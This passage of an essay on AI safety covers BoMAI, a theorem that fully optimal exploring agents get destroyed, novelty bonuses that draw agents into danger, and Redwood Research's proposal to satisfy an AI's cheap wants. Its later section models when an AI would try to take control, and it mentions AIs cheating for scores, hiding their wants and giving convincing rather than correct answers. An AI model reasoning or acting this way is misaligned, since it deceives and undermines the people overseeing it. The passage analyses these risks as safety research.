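The second assumption is that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis in which outside events affect the reward needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues then prove that choosing a small enough b makes the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless hypotheses arbitrarily close to 1.

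The argument depends mostly on this memory assumption. The intuition is that modeling a room and the world outside it takes more memory than modeling the room alone. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues found that memory use increased with the size of the environment among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks. They treat this as a proof of concept, and it is quite far from showing that the dangerous hypotheses about BoMAI's own reward would need more memory.

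The theorem also doesn't determine how many episodes must pass before BoMAI becomes unambitious, or what it might do before then. Even afterwards, BoMAI has an incentive to give its operator convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this less dangerous because developers can notice the problem and keep adjusting the system.

BoMAI is unambitious because it has a short horizon and is isolated. Its exploration is safe because the mentor chooses the actions; the fading of exploration only means that BoMAI needs the mentor less often.

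### Trying everything until something goes wrong

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study what happens when an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment does its own exploring. In any such environment, the agent's expected reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best still possible from its current situation.

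They prove that an agent of this kind will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many of its abilities before it could no longer do so.

The proof starts from an action the agent has stopped trying. The agent's past observations can't rule out that one more attempt would bring maximum reward forever, because a computable world where that is true could match all of them. An agent that never made the attempt would not be optimal in that world, so an agent that is optimal in every computable world must keep trying every action.

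If each attempt at something dangerous has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1%, that is 37% after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.005% after 10,000. The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to receive nearly maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one could safely stop exploring.

The theorem still applies when exploration fades. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Its probability of exploring falls to zero as it runs out of things to learn, but the theorem covers Inq because it still makes infinitely many attempts to explore.

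However, the theorem sets no time limit. An agent that explored with probability 1/t at step t would need more than 10⁴³⁰ steps to make 1,000 attempts on average. The Atari agents also aren't guaranteed to be optimal in every computable world, so the theorem can't be used to predict what will happen to them.

An agent can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up on being optimal everywhere. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can either take a safe action worth 0.5 points or press a button. The button gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 point from then on. The agent starts out 50% confident that the button will never give points and 25% confident that it already does. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing it once at the start raises the agent's average reward per step, weighted toward earlier steps, from 0.5 to at least 0.5875.

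If the agent presses the button at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the button will ever give a reward drops to about 1%. Another press would then bring the average to at most about 0.455, so the agent should stop pressing for good, even though it might miss out on a button that starts giving rewards at step 101. The agent's exploration is instrumental and has a clear end. A decay schedule that stops exploration completely would also avoid the theorem, with a similar risk of missing later rewards.

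Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, as BoMAI does. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often. In a simple simulated environment with a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. Its safety depends on choosing a mentor who won't cause the disaster it is meant to avoid. The mentor doesn't have to recognize every danger, since people may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar.

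### Danger as a source of novelty

Agents with exploration bonuses have no such mentor, and on *Montezuma's Revenge* the ones trained with random network distillation kept interacting with danger.

The bonus itself explains part of this. Burda and colleagues plotted it over one episode in which the agent crossed 17 rooms, and numbered 21 moments along the curve. Twelve were lost lives or narrow escapes from enemies. The agent had met such events many times before, so they produced smaller spikes than its first encounter with a torch. But these spikes still stood out from ordinary steps, and an agent that has run out of large bonuses will pursue small ones if nothing else is worth more.

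Agents that Burda and colleagues trained on novelty alone scored best when they interacted with objects, but had no incentive to continue once those interactions became repetitive. Dangerous situations should stay novel for longer than these interactions did, if Burda and colleagues are right that such situations remain rare in the agent's experience.

Burda and colleagues also divide the bonus by a running estimate of how much the total future bonus varies, to keep the reward on a consistent scale. If prediction errors shrink everywhere, though, the estimate should eventually shrink too, so the bonus the agent receives may fade less than the bonus before rescaling.

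This shows that a shrinking bonus can still favour risky behaviour when the risky places are the last ones that seem new, but not that novelty rewards make agents seek danger in general. An agent trained where accidents ended its access to novelty might learn to be careful.

### A small bonus and a penalty for falling

In August 2026, Malegaonkar and colleagues tested what happens when exploring can lose an agent points. In the invisible-path task, the agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1/128 of a point (about 0.008) for each fall, meaning a wrong step that sent it back to the start. An agent that knew the path would never fall, so the penalty didn't change the best policy.

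Without a bonus, agents of all six designs stopped making progress. They avoided the penalty by staying on squares they had learned were safe until the episode ended after 128 steps. None reached the goal in 20 million steps of training. Their actions still varied a lot, but only within the safe area.

Adding either E3B or NovelD changed this, usually within the first few thousand steps. The table gives results for two of the designs, GatedDeltaNet and a common memory network called a GRU:

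| Agent | Bonus | Falls per episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | none | 0 | 0% |
| GRU | E3B | 14.0 | 22% |
| GRU | NovelD | 6.1 | 16% |
| GatedDeltaNet | none | 0 | 0% |
| GatedDeltaNet | E3B | 7.0 | 63% |
| GatedDeltaNet | NovelD | 6.7 | 66% |

Averaged over training, E3B's bonus per step was 2.6 times the penalty, while NovelD's was only 0.3 times. Yet NovelD helped GatedDeltaNet just as much.

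Malegaonkar and colleagues interpret the freeze as a failure to gather experience. The agents without a bonus never reached the goal, so they had no success to learn from. On this reading, the bonus worked by getting the agents moving again and didn't need to outweigh the penalty.

The point about missing experience seems right, but the figure of 0.3 doesn't show whether the bonus outweighed the penalty. NovelD rewards only first visits, so most of its reward comes on a few steps. At the average rate, a full episode yields about 0.29 points. If an agent entered ten new squares, each would earn it about 0.029 points, nearly four times the penalty for a fall. The bonus may therefore have exceeded the penalty when the agent had to decide whether to risk falling.

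This result may hold a safety lesson, though Malegaonkar and colleagues don't draw one. Engineers might use a penalty to keep an agent away from something, but here a bonus that was small on average was enough to raise falls from zero to at least six per episode. If falling had meant breaking equipment, the penalty would not have prevented the damage.

That inference needs some care, because seven falls subtract only about 0.05 points, while a 63% chance of reaching the goal is worth 0.63. All the agents with a bonus in the table came out ahead on the task reward, even after the penalties for their falls. The bonus therefore led them to accept a penalty smaller than their gain. A better test for safety would make the penalty for each fall larger than the reward for reaching the goal, and then check whether a small bonus still made agents fall.

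The effect also depended on the task, as a comparable penalty for moving caused no freeze in another maze. Malegaonkar and colleagues explain that this maze had no equivalent safe place to get stuck. But an agent there could have repeated an action that carried no penalty, so their explanation may be incomplete.

### Giving an AI what it cheaply wants

Another way to limit conduct is to satisfy a motive instead of reducing the reward for it. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends giving an AI nearly everything it wants that developers can cheaply provide, as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control.

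The main analogy is hunger. People generally don't steal food when they can easily get it honestly, but many would if they had no other way to eat. In the same way, an AI that wants high scores might cheat to get them, and developers could remove its reason to cheat by giving it a high score whether or not it cheats.

Redwood Research suggests finding the right payment by experiment. Developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99% chance of the cheap thing it wants most. They would adjust the payment until the AI has no preference between the two, then pay that amount whenever it appears to cooperate.

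If the AI has only cheap wants and gets nothing when caught, it should try to take control only when

chance of success > 0.99 × confidence that developers will pay

If the AI is 90% confident that the developers will keep their promise, the threshold is about 89%. At 50% confidence, it falls to about 50%, so the arrangement depends heavily on whether the AI believes the promise. Unlike the paperclip agent, this AI also has something to lose, because taking control might secure the last 1% of what it wants, but a failed attempt would lose the other 99%.

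The proposal isn't specifically about curiosity and is hard to apply to a desire for novelty. If an AI wants only the number that the bonus produces, developers can simply give it that number. If it wants to see new things, a single reward won't satisfy it for long, but a steady supply of harmless puzzles might. If it wants to explore particular systems that it hasn't been allowed to access, satisfying it may take a lot of resources or be unsafe.

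Redwood Research also warns that a satisfied AI might put less effort into its work, that retraining it to try harder might make it want more than developers can cheaply provide, and that an AI might hide what it wants. When the post's author tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of this kind, although in one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a charity donation. This is too little evidence to tell whether the method works. Redwood Research also doesn't expect the method to hold back an AI vastly more powerful than people.

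The most serious warning is that satisfying an AI's easily satisfied wants could leave its harmful aims in control. In Redwood Research's simplified example, easily satisfied wants make up 90% of an AI's motivation and ambitious, harmful aims make up the rest. Once the easy wants were satisfied, the ambitious aims would drive its behavior almost entirely. The AI would still have some reason to behave, because getting caught would end its rewards. But developers would need to be fairly confident that nearly all of its unintended motives were easy to satisfy, which is much harder than finding one such motive.
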